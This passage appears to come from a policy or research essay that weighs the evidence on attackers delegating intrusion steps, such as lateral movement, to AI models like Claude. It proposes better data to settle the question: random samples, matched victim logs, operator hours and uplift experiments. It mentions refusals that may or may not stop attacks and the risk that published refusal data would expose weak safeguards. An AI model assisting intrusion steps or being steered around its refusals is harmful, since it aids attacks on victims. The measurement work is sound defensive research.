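One well-documented case is enough to show that attackers have delegated a step to an AI model at least once, even if the reported cases are unrepresentative. The evidence that they have delegated lateral movement is strong, because Anthropic found it in several operations and TrendAI described it in an attack that it investigated separately.

The reports can also provide minimum counts. If Anthropic classified the accounts correctly, at least 54 used Claude for lateral movement, however many others it missed. But we can't use that count to estimate what share of all attackers who use AI use it for lateral movement, because the 832 accounts aren't a random sample of those attackers.

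The reports give the least support to claims about added harm, which require the number of attacks, their outcomes and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. A report may establish that an agent stole data in three hours, but a person might have stolen the same data in two days. The victim's loss would have been much the same, so AI would have added little harm unless someone could have stopped the slower theft or the attacker used the time saved to steal from someone else.

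### Data that would settle more

A random sample would fix much of the selection problem with little effort. Suppose the developer with 1,000 banned accounts drew 100 of them at random and found five in which AI acted inside a network. The true share would probably be between about 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but it is a far better estimate than the 68% from 59 handpicked cases.

Developers and investigators could also describe their cases in a common format. For each attack step, they would record the level of delegation, the model if known, the outcome, and who confirmed it. The new ATT&CK categories that Guru and colleagues proposed would cover part of this, but they wouldn't by themselves show whether the attack worked or how much human time it took.

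The number of hours operators worked would be the most direct evidence of how much labour an attack takes. A developer can't see what operators do away from the model, but Anthropic published review times for two parts of the GTG-1002 campaign. If developers published review times for every case, including the unsuccessful ones, readers could tell whether those two were typical.

Finding out whether a stolen password or an exploit worked requires matching the AI developer's records with the victim's logs. Companies could do this privately and publish only whether the victim's evidence confirmed each step. Matching the records would also help show whether refusals stopped attackers. If a model refused to help with a step and the victim's logs show it happening an hour later, the refusal didn't stop the attack, although it may have slowed it down.

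Measuring uplift requires an experiment. Testers could randomly give half of a group of trained volunteers access to a capable model and have everyone attack the same range, with human defenders on duty. Beginners and experts should be tested as separate groups, because the model might give beginners knowledge they lack but only save experts time. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would supply the defenders. The volunteers would still differ from criminals, who choose their own targets and can wait for an easy one.

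Publishing more data has risks. A table of refusals by attack step would show attackers where a developer's safeguards are weakest, and detailed cases could reveal how investigators identify attackers' accounts. Victims may also not want anyone to know how an intruder got in. Developers could reduce these risks by delaying publication or giving the detailed records to a trusted outside body that publishes only totals. Anthropic has already shared some of its data with Verizon.
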